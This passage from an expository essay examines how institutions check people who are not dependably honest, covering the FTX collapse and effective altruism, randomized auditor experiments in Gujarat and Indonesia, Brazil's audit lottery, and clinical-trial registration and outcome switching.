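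Some of the movement's leaders, by contrast, had heard warnings. Bankman-Fried founded Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, who had run the Centre for Effective Altruism, and recruited heavily from the movement. In April 2018 Mac Aulay left with a large part of the staff. She later said they quit partly over concerns about risk management and business ethics.

Charlotte Alter reported in Time in March 2023 that people had warned several of the movement's leaders about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019. They called him untrustworthy and said he refused to adopt ordinary business practices. According to Alter's sources, some leaders treated the affair as a typical start-up quarrel. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had lent Alameda a large amount of cryptocurrency, asked for his money back. Nobody issued a public warning. Alameda survived, FTX opened in 2019, and its rapid success probably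 made the people who had left look wrong.

They knew that FTX's future founder kept poor records and took reckless risks. This was a good reason to insist on proper controls before taking his money or praising him in public, even if it didn't justify accusing him of a crime. They couldn't have warned anyone about the theft of FTX deposits, because FTX didn't exist yet.

### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried argued publicly, for example in a 2022 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that a donor should be close to indifferent to risk and try to maximise the expected amount given away. Someone who spends money on themselves soon gets less from each extra dollar, so caution makes sense for them, but a second billion dollars given to charity may do almost as much good as the first. His argument is reasonable for a small donor, whose gains and losses barely change the total that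 a cause receives.

In a March 2022 podcast, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the doubling created a second world that was really separate and equally valuable. Cowen objected that repeated play would leave nothing. Bankman-Fried answered that it might also lead to an enormously valuable existence.

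If a player starts with 1 and stakes everything each time, the results are as follows:

| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | Amount left if every round is won | Average over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | about 1 in 420 trillion | about 1.1 quadrillion | 2.69 |

The average rises by 2% each round, so a player who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop. But with each round the chance of having anything left falls towards zero, and the whole average comes from that increasingly unlikely case.

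Smaller stakes can have a similar effect. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising the long-run growth of a gambler's money, the gambler stakes a fraction 2*p* − 1 of it on an even-money bet, where *p* is the chance of winning. In Cowen's game that is 2%. Someone who stakes 10% each time will have, on average, 7.4 times their starting money after 1,000 rounds, but the median player will have only 5% of it. In 2020 Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that in one hypothetical bet he would stake about five times the Kelly amount, because he valued money almost linearly.

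Someone who cares only about the average outcome can accept near-certain ruin without contradicting themselves, so the arithmetic doesn't refute Bankman-Fried. But he was betting with other people's money, so the worst outcome was much worse than zero. Suppose that losing a stake of 1 also does harm *h* to others. One round of Cowen's game is then worth 0.51 − 0.49(1 + *h*), or 0.02 − 0.49*h*, which is negative once *h* exceeds about 4% of the stake. Above that level, even a donor with no aversion to risk should refuse the bet. By the same calculation, what he did with the deposits had negative expected value unless Alameda's odds were far better than these.

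### Altruism, pretence or ordinary fraud

Some people think Bankman-Fried's moral views led him to commit the fraud. Ellison's testimony is the best evidence for this. She said he told her that rules against lying and stealing didn't fit his utilitarianism, which held that only doing the most good overall mattered. She also said he would flip a coin if losing destroyed the world, as long as winning made it more than twice as good. A person who believes this can treat customers' deposits as money that would do more good elsewhere.

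Others think the altruism was mostly a pretence. Shortly after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked Bankman-Fried by message whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front, and he replied that a lot of it was. He later said he had meant the ethical image that companies cultivate, not his own giving. Before he was famous, he had given away a large part of his salary from a trading firm, which is hard to explain as a plan to win the trust of customers he didn't yet have.

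It may also have been a fairly ordinary fraud, in which someone with access to other people's money used it to cover losses and then lied about it. The use of deposits to repay Alameda's lenders and the spending on luxury property both fit this explanation well. On this view, donors had little chance of detecting the fraud, since professional investors with far more at stake also failed to detect it.

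These explanations can all be partly true, and an unreliable altruist could fit all three. The ordinary one seems to need the fewest assumptions about the events of 2022, although Ellison's testimony suggests that Bankman-Fried's moral views made the decision easier. Which explanation is right matters less than one might expect for the design of institutions, because keeping deposits where the owner can't reach them would have worked in every case. Teaching donors better ethics would help only if bad ethics caused the fraud, and distrusting people who talk about altruism would help only if the talk was false.

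### MacAskill's account and the reforms

William MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found effective altruism, had persuaded Bankman-Fried, when Bankman-Fried was a student, to earn money to give away. He was also an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, which made large grants in 2022. That year he recommended Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk as a possible partner in buying Twitter, and vouched for him when Musk asked. The Future Fund's team, including MacAskill, resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. MacAskill wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed his friends and ignored the movement's long-standing emphasis on honesty.

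In a fuller account in April 2024, MacAskill said he had not suspected fraud and had understood the 2018 split as a dispute about how Bankman-Fried managed Alameda. He doubted that a careful moral calculation had led to the crime, because such a calculation would have included the enormous harm if the fraud were discovered. He cited Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who interviewed white-collar criminals and found that they had seldom weighed the pros and cons of their crimes.

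Critics weren't satisfied. Cowen pointed out that specialists in foreseeing threats to humanity had missed a threat to their own funding. This criticism is a little unfair, since FTX was lying to them and fooled professional investors too. A more serious one is that leaders kept lending Bankman-Fried their reputations after hearing private warnings.

Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. In December 2023 it announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. Rob Bensinger, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the investigation was too narrow and called for a wider one into what had gone wrong. Rebecca Kagan, who had resigned from the board of Effective Ventures, said that leaders had made serious mistakes and called for an independent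 investigation.

The same issue had come up in FTX's own bankruptcy, where the new management and a committee of creditors opposed appointing an independent examiner, but an appeals court ordered one. According to Fortune (2024), the court noted that an examiner must publish the findings, whereas a company or creditors' committee that investigates internally need not. No court or other outside body could force the movement to undergo a similar examination with published findings.

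Effective Ventures agreed to return about $27 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. MacAskill left its board, and it began turning its projects into independent organisations. A small working group also drew up advice on boards, conflicts of interest and whistleblowing. These changes should make it easier for someone inside a charity to raise a concern, but they don't give the charity any right to see a donor's accounts. A charity that insisted on seeing them might lose the money to one that didn't ask.

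## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and road audits in Indonesia

FTX chose and paid its own auditors and could dismiss them, which is normal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they didn't know of any market in which the audited party does not hire the auditor. In 2002, three former heads of the American stock market regulator argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

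Economists have tested alternatives in two large field experiments. In Gujarat, India, they changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. In Indonesia, Benjamin Olken compared government auditors with villagers as a check on theft from road projects.

### Auditors who worked for the polluters

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court then ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit, in addition to inspections by the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

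On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and had to renew their certificates every two years. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could decertify dishonest auditors. If a plant filed no report, the board could close it and cut off its water and electricity.

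But the plants hired and paid the auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant would cost around 40,000. An auditor has to visit three times, take samples and send them to a laboratory, so at that price some auditors probably skipped some measurements. The board thought the reports were useless and barely looked at them. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board wasn't acting on them, but lost.

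### Four changes at once

Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly chose 233 of them for a new system. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
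- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings. These backchecks were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit. Auditors knew the odds, but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

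To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of the other 240 plants near the end of the second year. They didn't warn the auditors or pass the results to the board.

Auditors under the old system had reported that 7% of plants emitted more particulates (soot and dust) than the law allowed, but according to the backchecks, 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the backcheck readings would have bunched in that range too.

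Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor who lied only to protect clients would have had no reason to overstate their pollution. More likely, many auditors wrote down a safe number to avoid the cost of measuring.

Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings showed compliance with the limit, compared with 56% of the backchecks, so about 29% of the readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some lying continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with only 14% of the backchecks.

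### The same auditors under both systems

The new system might simply have attracted more honest auditors. If so, extending it to every plant would achieve much less, because the dishonest auditors would have to do some of the work. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second.

Readings under the new system were 15 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Within the same audit firm, the difference was 18 points. So the same firms reported differently depending on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone would check. This also makes it unlikely that higher pay made them honest by making them richer, since they would have been just as rich when they audited their other clients.

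Some firms employed several teams and could have sent the more careful ones to the plants where they expected backchecks, so the results may not show that the same people did better work. When the researchers compared audits directly with backchecks within the same firm, they found an improvement similar in size to their other estimates, but too uncertain to rule out chance. This is still some of the best evidence that institutions can get good work out of people who are not dependably good, since the designers of the new system didn't have to find honest auditors or make anyone more virtuous.

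It is much less clear which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all four. Testing every combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too small to measure anything reliably.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe. If plants could still choose their auditors, backchecks would do little, because auditors known for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring pollution.

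Two comparisons hint at the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. After the colleges backchecked some plants under the old system, the audit firms involved also began to report more accurately at plants under that system, presumably because they realised that checks could happen there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes at the same time could explain the results.

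### Cleaner water, mostly from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

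The exact size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly influenced the average. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were probably real, since those plants had long records of violations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the board penalized them most heavily. When its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. In the deterrence formula, honest audits raised *p*, the chance of detection, for every polluter, but *F*, the penalty, stayed small for most of them.

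Each year, about 30% of the plants in the new system submitted no audit report. Some had closed or said the rules didn't apply to them, while others risked a penalty.

A blogger on Indian public policy, gulzar05 (2015), doubted that it took a long and expensive trial to show that independent auditors are better than auditors whom the polluters choose and pay. The old system was so bad that almost any change might have improved it, and some Indian states already used randomly assigned auditors for small building works. The criticism is fair if the trial's aim was to discover the idea. But gulzar05 also thought the trial gave reformers the evidence they needed to overcome resistance inside the board. The trial also measured how often the auditors' readings were false.

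The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Digging up roads to find the missing money

The Indonesian experiment was about theft. A national programme, paid for by a World Bank loan, gave a typical village about $8,800, often to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A village team bought the materials and hired the workers. It received the money in three instalments, and to get the second and third it had to account for its spending at a public meeting. Only 30 to 50 of an average village's 2,500 or so adults came to these meetings, and most belonged to the village elite.

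*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) estimated how much money the teams were stealing in 608 villages. After each road was finished, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random places along it. They measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel to calculate how much material the road contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers and recent buyers what materials cost, and asked workers what they had earned. Olken then compared the estimated cost of the road with what the village said it had spent.

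Some material always gets lost during construction, even if nobody steals anything. To find out how much to allow for this, Olken built four short test roads, measured everything that went into them, and had engineers dig them up too.

He defined the missing share as the natural log of reported spending minus the natural log of estimated spending. A village that reported $8,000 for a road worth $6,300 would be missing ln(8,000/6,300), or about 24%, the average he found. The level of missing spending depends on the allowance for ordinary losses, so it is less reliable than the differences between villages.

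Villages normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 randomly chosen villages, a member of Olken's team announced before construction began that auditors would certainly come, and the audit agency later confirmed this by letter. Olken separately chose 401 villages at random, nearly half of them among the 283, and tried to get more people there to attend the meetings. The table shows the share of spending that went missing without and with each change.

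| Change | Main road costs | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | 27.7% → 19.2% | 24.0% → 16.2% | 31.2% → 23.1% |
| Invitations to meetings | 25.2% → 23.0% | 20.9% → 22.1% | 36.9% → 18.0% |
| Invitations and comment forms | 25.2% → 22.8% | 20.9% → 18.0% | 36.9% → 26.7% |

Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or almost a third. Estimates range from about five to nine points, depending on the statistical method. Most of the reduction seems to have come from the threat of an audit. Auditors visited some of these villages during construction and others only after the engineers had finished measuring, and missing spending did not differ significantly between the two groups.

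The reduction also seems to reflect less theft rather than better builders. If the audits had brought in more competent people, the cheap aspects of construction, such as the shape of the rocks and the grade of the road, should have improved too, but they didn't.

### What a certain audit could miss

Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages where everyone knew the auditors were coming. Village teams rarely inflated prices, which an auditor could easily check with a supplier. They overstated quantities instead, which were harder to check because much of the material was under the surface of the road.

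The government's auditors found some problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. Half of the villages hadn't kept their daily ledger properly, and 38% hadn't followed the rules for choosing suppliers. A missing receipt looks suspicious, but a prosecutor can't do much with it. So the chance of punishment, which is the probability that belongs in the deterrence formula, was far lower than the 100% chance of an audit.

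Officials probably feared embarrassment more. The auditors read out their findings at open village meetings, and the audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimated that only about 6% of the money went missing in those villages.

Officials may also have benefited by favouring relatives for jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. These are large increases, since only about 30% of households overall had such work. A team leader who wanted a good road might also hire relatives because they are easier to trust, but Olken thought favouritism more likely. People with many social ties, who should also have been easier to trust, didn't get significantly more work when an audit was coming. If he is right,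 the gain from the audits was partly offset by more favouritism in hiring, which the auditors didn't check. A similar problem arises with surgeons' death rates.

Even so, the audits paid for themselves. *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, J-PAL's summary of the trial, reports that each audit cost about $500 and left the village about $245 better off after all costs. Olken suspected that giving each village a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might have achieved most of the benefit for much less money, but he didn't test this.

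### Why villagers caught so little

Many development organisations hoped that villagers would make better monitors than officials because, unlike an auditor from the capital, they would use the road. To help villagers take part, Olken's team handed out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. The invitations mattered because people in Java consider it rude to attend a village meeting without one, and the village head normally decides who gets one. In some villages the invitation came with an anonymous comment form that people could drop in a sealed box.

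Attendance from outside the elite rose from about 16 to 29 people per meeting, and villagers returned around 140 completed forms per meeting. Meetings with more guests were somewhat more likely to discuss corruption, but they seldom took drastic action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding the money back. The forms raised the share of meetings that took such action by only 1.5 percentage points. Overall, neither version had a statistically significant effect on missing spending.

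The invitations did reduce theft of wages, by roughly 14 to 22 percentage points depending on the method. A common trick was to persuade villagers to work for nothing, as a contribution to the community, and then bill the project as though they had been paid. A labourer who learned of this at a meeting could demand the money. But most of the budget went on materials, and the invitations had no effect on theft of those.

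Olken's explanation is free-riding, which means leaving others to do work that benefits everyone. He estimated that each dollar's worth of stolen materials reduces the road's future benefits by $3.41. If a team steals $100 of gravel, the village loses $341, or about 14 cents for each of its 2,500 adults, and few people would publicly accuse a powerful neighbour over so little. The labourer, however, could recover all his missing wages.

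It is also possible that the villagers didn't know about the gravel. Olken doubts this, because in a separate study he found that villagers' suspicions of corruption were related to inflated prices for materials but not to missing wages. But they weren't related to missing quantities of materials either, which was how most of the theft took place, so ignorance may have mattered more than he allows. His best evidence for free-riding is that the invitations did less to protect wages where more workers came from other villages and couldn't attend.

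Village elites could also weaken the check without openly opposing it. Olken randomly varied who delivered the comment forms. Missing spending fell by about five to nine points when schools sent the forms home with children, although some of these estimates could be due to chance. It didn't fall at all when neighbourhood heads handed them out, and the comments were slightly more favourable to the project. The neighbourhood heads had apparently given the forms to people who were likely to approve.

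In both Gujarat and Indonesia, the people under review could influence who reviewed them, and the resulting reports were too favorable. The Indonesian result suggests that communities monitor well when each person has something of their own to protect, such as wages, school meals or medical treatment, and when the officials concerned can't choose who takes part. Professional auditors are more useful when the loss is spread thinly over many people. The harm from a hidden bet is often spread even more thinly than the cost of the gravel.

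### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began to pick municipalities by public lottery and audit how they had spent federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), compared mayors whose audit results came out before the 2004 elections with mayors whose equally bad results came out afterwards. When the auditors had found two cases of corruption, publishing them before the vote reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points. The effect was stronger where a local radio station could spread the news.

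With Eric Avis, they later studied municipalities that the lottery had picked more than once. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), they estimated that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made subsequent legal action 20% more likely. They attributed most of the reduction to fear of legal and other consequences rather than fear of losing elections.

The 8% reduction in Brazil is much smaller than the fall of almost a third in Indonesia. The two studies measured corruption differently, but the threat of an audit also differed. Indonesian villages knew they would be audited, whereas a Brazilian mayor whose town had already been audited would probably not face another audit for years. Audits seem to deter people mainly when they expect another one. However, the Brazilian effect lasted beyond a single project, which neither of the other experiments ran long enough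 to show.

### Who audits the auditors

The people who check auditors can be corrupt too, and the Indonesian audit agency itself had a reputation for corruption. Olken could test its work because his engineers had filled in the same checklist independently. Villages that scored well with the auditors on administration also tended to have less money missing, so the auditors weren't simply selling good reports. But Olken pointed out that his experiment was brief, and that over several years villages might get to know their auditors well enough to bribe them. He suggested rotating the auditors often or doing fewer audits with heavier punishments.

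In Gujarat, the colleges that did the backchecks were certified only for a more polluting class of plant, so they could never become the auditors of the plants they visited. Collusion was also harder because they measured something definite and their visits were brief and unpredictable. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledged that the effect might fade if auditors and backcheckers eventually began to cooperate.

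A backcheck can work without anyone being perfectly honest, as long as the auditor believes that a second person with different interests may measure the same thing and report a different number. An auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees (about $350) per plant. A plant that feared closure could probably afford a bribe of that size, so the prospect of losing future work must also have helped keep auditors honest.

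Backchecking works best when a second person can still check the facts. Pollution can vary from week to week, but a backchecker can take another sample. It would be much harder to backcheck an auditor's judgment of whether a founder's ten-year plan was wise.

### What Gujarat adopted and what it left out

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but they needed permission from the High Court, which had created the existing system, and the new rules were not introduced until January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random across the state, so neither the plants nor the regulators can choose the auditors. The plants pay a fixed fee.

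The board left out the backchecks. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by the non-profit that had funded the evaluation, officials were still only reading through the audit reports that year. A former official said the board had taken up the feasible suggestions and kept the rest for later. Nobody gave a specific reason, but 3ie suggested that the board might lack staff or money, or that existing auditors might have too much influence.

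This is a serious omission if Duflo and colleagues are right that the four parts depend on one another. A randomly assigned auditor with a fixed fee no longer needs to please clients to get hired again. But the auditor can still save money by inventing readings, or accept a bribe, with little risk that anyone will repeat the measurements. The trial tested all four parts together, so its 80% reduction in false compliance doesn't show how well the partial version works.

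Later evidence is not encouraging. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined the board's work up to 2021 in *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat*. According to Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning*, it found that the scheme's audit reports weren't public and lacked data on chimney emissions, which defeated the scheme's purpose. The board also had 105 vacant posts while supervising nearly 31,000 industrial plants.

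Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted widely on versions of the Gujarat scheme, but neither state had adopted one by 2019, and plants there could still certify their own compliance. Unlike Gujarat, these states had no system of outside auditors to reform and no court order requiring one.

Some of the same researchers have since worked with the board to test a market in Surat in which plants trade permits to emit particulates. All 344 plants in the trial were already installing devices that measure their emissions continuously, and half of them, chosen at random, joined the market. J-PAL reports that these plants cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the rest. Since both groups had the devices, better measurement alone can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that every extra unit of pollution costs money in a permit market, whereas under the old system mainly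 the very worst plants risked penalties. In the neighbouring state of Maharashtra, the researchers helped to publish star ratings of large polluters. Early results suggested that a public rating made the regulator more likely to take formal action against a plant.

In August 2025, India's national government introduced outside environmental auditors nationwide. The Environment Audit Rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) require random assignment and bar auditors from having family or financial ties to the projects they examine. But the rules also let a project's owner commission an audit, and it isn't obvious how that fits with random assignment. They leave who pays, and how much, to later guidelines.

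In Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), Debadityo Sinha of the legal think tank Vidhi warned that the new system creates an industry of auditors, which could give in to pressure from companies or the government if its supervising agency is not independent. The National Productivity Council, a body under the commerce ministry, became that agency in March 2026 for a five-year term. On 26 May, its website still listed the application forms for auditors as available soon.

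## Registering medical trials in advance and paying people to find errors

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because a second person could measure the same chimney, but someone reading a medical journal can't repeat a trial's measurements. The researchers decide what to measure, how to analyse it and which results to report, and a paper showing that a treatment works usually does more for their careers than one showing no effect. They may want to help patients, but they have little reason to look for flaws in a welcome result.

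Since about 2000, journals and regulators have pushed researchers to announce in advance what they will measure. More recently, some scientists have begun paying people or using software to look for mistakes in published papers.

### How a useless drug can appear to work

Suppose a trial compares a useless drug with a placebo. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. So a trial that measures one outcome has a 5% chance of a false positive. But a heart trial can measure deaths, strokes, blood pressure, cholesterol and much else, each at several dates. If there are 20 outcomes and they are independent of each other, the chances are:

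- no false positive: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%
- at least one false positive: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Some of these flukes will make the drug look harmful. The chance of at least one in its favour is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If companies tested 100 useless drugs this way, about 40 trials would produce a favourable result, compared with two or three if each trial had only one outcome. The true figure would be lower than 40 but still far too high, because real outcomes overlap: a group that happens to have fewer heart attacks will probably also have fewer deaths.

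Measuring 20 outcomes is fine if readers know about all of them, because they can then ask for stronger evidence, for example by dividing the 5% threshold by 20, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 5%. They can't make this correction if they see only the one significant outcome. The researchers may hardly notice the flaw themselves, because once they have seen the data, they can easily decide that the outcome that improved was always the important one.

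### Naming the outcome in advance

The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. In 2005 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would consider only trials registered in advance, and thousands of journals now claim to follow this policy. Researchers enter the treatment, the planned number of participants and the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked. The registry dates each entry, makes it public and keeps earlier versions.

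Registering a trial in advance is a fairly weak precommitment, because researchers can still report something else. But it makes their promise legible, since anyone can compare the registry entry with the paper. Researchers can also change the plan for good reasons, such as a shortage of participants, and the CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials call only for openness about the change. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* says that authors should report every major change, when it was made and why.

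### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same American government institute, and counted how many found a significant effect on the primary outcome.

| When the results came out | Trials | Benefit | No significant effect | Harm |
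|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 (none registered before publication) | 30 | 17 | 12 | 1 |
| 2000 or later (all registered before publication) | 25 | 2 | 22 | 1 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Twelve of the 25 later trials did find a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to present that as the main result, about half of the later trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

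However, a lot else changed over the period. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones themselves. Trials of niacin, a vitamin that doctors once prescribed for cholesterol, show how hard it is to separate these explanations. The Coronary Drug Project, which reported in 1975, found no effect on deaths during its original follow-up period, but a later, unplanned follow-up found that niacin reduced them. In 2011 a registered trial called AIM-HIGH gave niacin to patients already taking statins and found no benefit. The earlier result may have been a chance effect of when deaths were counted, or niacin may help only people who don't take statins.

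Kaplan and Irvin found less support for other explanations. The later trials didn't use tougher comparisons, since 64% of them tested the treatment against a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. The supply of promising new heart drugs was shrinking, but nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.

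The earlier trials also tended to have easier targets. About half of them measured success by something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. But this can't explain much of the drop, because among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before the registry opened, so many of them must have registered partway through, when the researchers had already chosen their outcomes and perhaps seen some data. And because every later trial registered and no earlier one did, the comparison can't separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. Registration probably explains part of it, but we can't tell from these trials how much.

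For comparison, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. By that standard, the share of heart trials favouring the treatment was unusually high before 2000 and unusually low afterwards.

### Accepting a paper before the results exist

A format called the Registered Report stops journals from preferring positive results, which registration alone does not do. Researchers send a journal their question and methods before they collect any data, and reviewers criticise the plan while there is still time to change it. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results are, provided the researchers follow it.

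In the earlier example of a hidden bet, outsiders deterred the taker by raising *pF*, the chance of detection times the penalty. A Registered Report instead reduces the gain from winning the bet, because an author who will be published whatever the results has much less to gain from a false positive. The system therefore relies less on catching anyone.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports.

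Researchers chose the format themselves, so the two groups may have tested different kinds of hypotheses. Those who expect a positive result have less need for a guarantee that the journal will publish a negative one. Many early Registered Reports also repeated older experiments whose results people already doubted. If all psychologists used the format, the share of positive results might therefore be higher than 44%.

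But 96% is too high whatever explains the 44%. A study can miss a real effect by chance. If a typical study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a common target, then only 80% of papers would report success even if every hypothesis in psychology were true. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need to be right almost every time and run much larger studies than they usually do. It's far more likely that many negative results never reached a journal, or that authors kept analysing the data until something became significant.

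### How often the outcome changes

Registration has not stopped researchers from switching outcomes. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 articles on the subject, nearly all about medicine. It estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had at least one discrepancy in a primary outcome and 50% to 75% in a secondary outcome. Many of the articles didn't record whether researchers had disclosed these changes, so some of them may have done so.

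One of its examples is a trial of an ultrasound treatment for tremor, whose registered primary outcome was a measure of safety, the severity of complications. The primary outcome in the published paper was instead a measure of benefit, how much the patients' hand tremor had improved after three months.

Some researchers also edit their registry entries. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* looked at 51 trials whose registered outcomes had changed substantially. In 61% of them, the researchers recorded the change after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome, and in another 37% they did so after publication. In nine out of ten, the researchers never disclosed the change in either the registry or the paper. A reader who compares such a paper with the current registry entry will find that they match, and will discover the change only by checking older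 versions of the entry.

### Letters to the editors

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested what happens when outsiders point out these discrepancies. Over six weeks in late 2015, they checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals against the protocol or registry entry from before each trial began. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without saying these were new.

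Of the 67 trials, 58 broke the CONSORT guidelines, which all five journals were listed as endorsing. The team wrote to the journals about each one.

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 20 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 20 | 16 |
| JAMA | 11 | 0 |
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 |
| BMJ | 2 | 2 |

The Lancet took an average of 150 days to print its letters, although it gives readers only two weeks to send them. Across the 58 trials, only one letter led to a formal correction of the outcomes, in the BMJ.

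Some of the editors' explanations were poor. The New England Journal and JAMA said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, yet their papers included outcomes that had not been planned. JAMA regarded inaccuracies in a registry as mainly a matter for the people who run it. Annals said it preferred to check papers against trial protocols, but none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began. One paper described its protocol as available on request, but when Goldacre and colleagues asked for it, the drug company replied that it was confidential.

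Annals argued more convincingly that the discrepancies it had reviewed didn't change what the trials meant. Leaving out a minor secondary outcome often makes no difference to patients, and Goldacre and colleagues accept that some misreporting probably doesn't alter a trial's overall finding. They counted breaches of a guideline, which doesn't show that 58 trials misled doctors, but editors still have to notice a switched outcome before they can judge whether it matters.

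The editors were also judging complaints about their own work, so the journal wasn't an outside check here, as it can be when it judges researchers. Printing a letter would show readers that the editors had missed something.

### Somebody has to compare the two

The New England Journal also said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registration. Making that comparison took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial, even with practice. The problem resembles that of the stolen gravel in Indonesia. Every doctor and patient benefits a little if someone checks, but hardly anyone gains enough to spend that much time on it.

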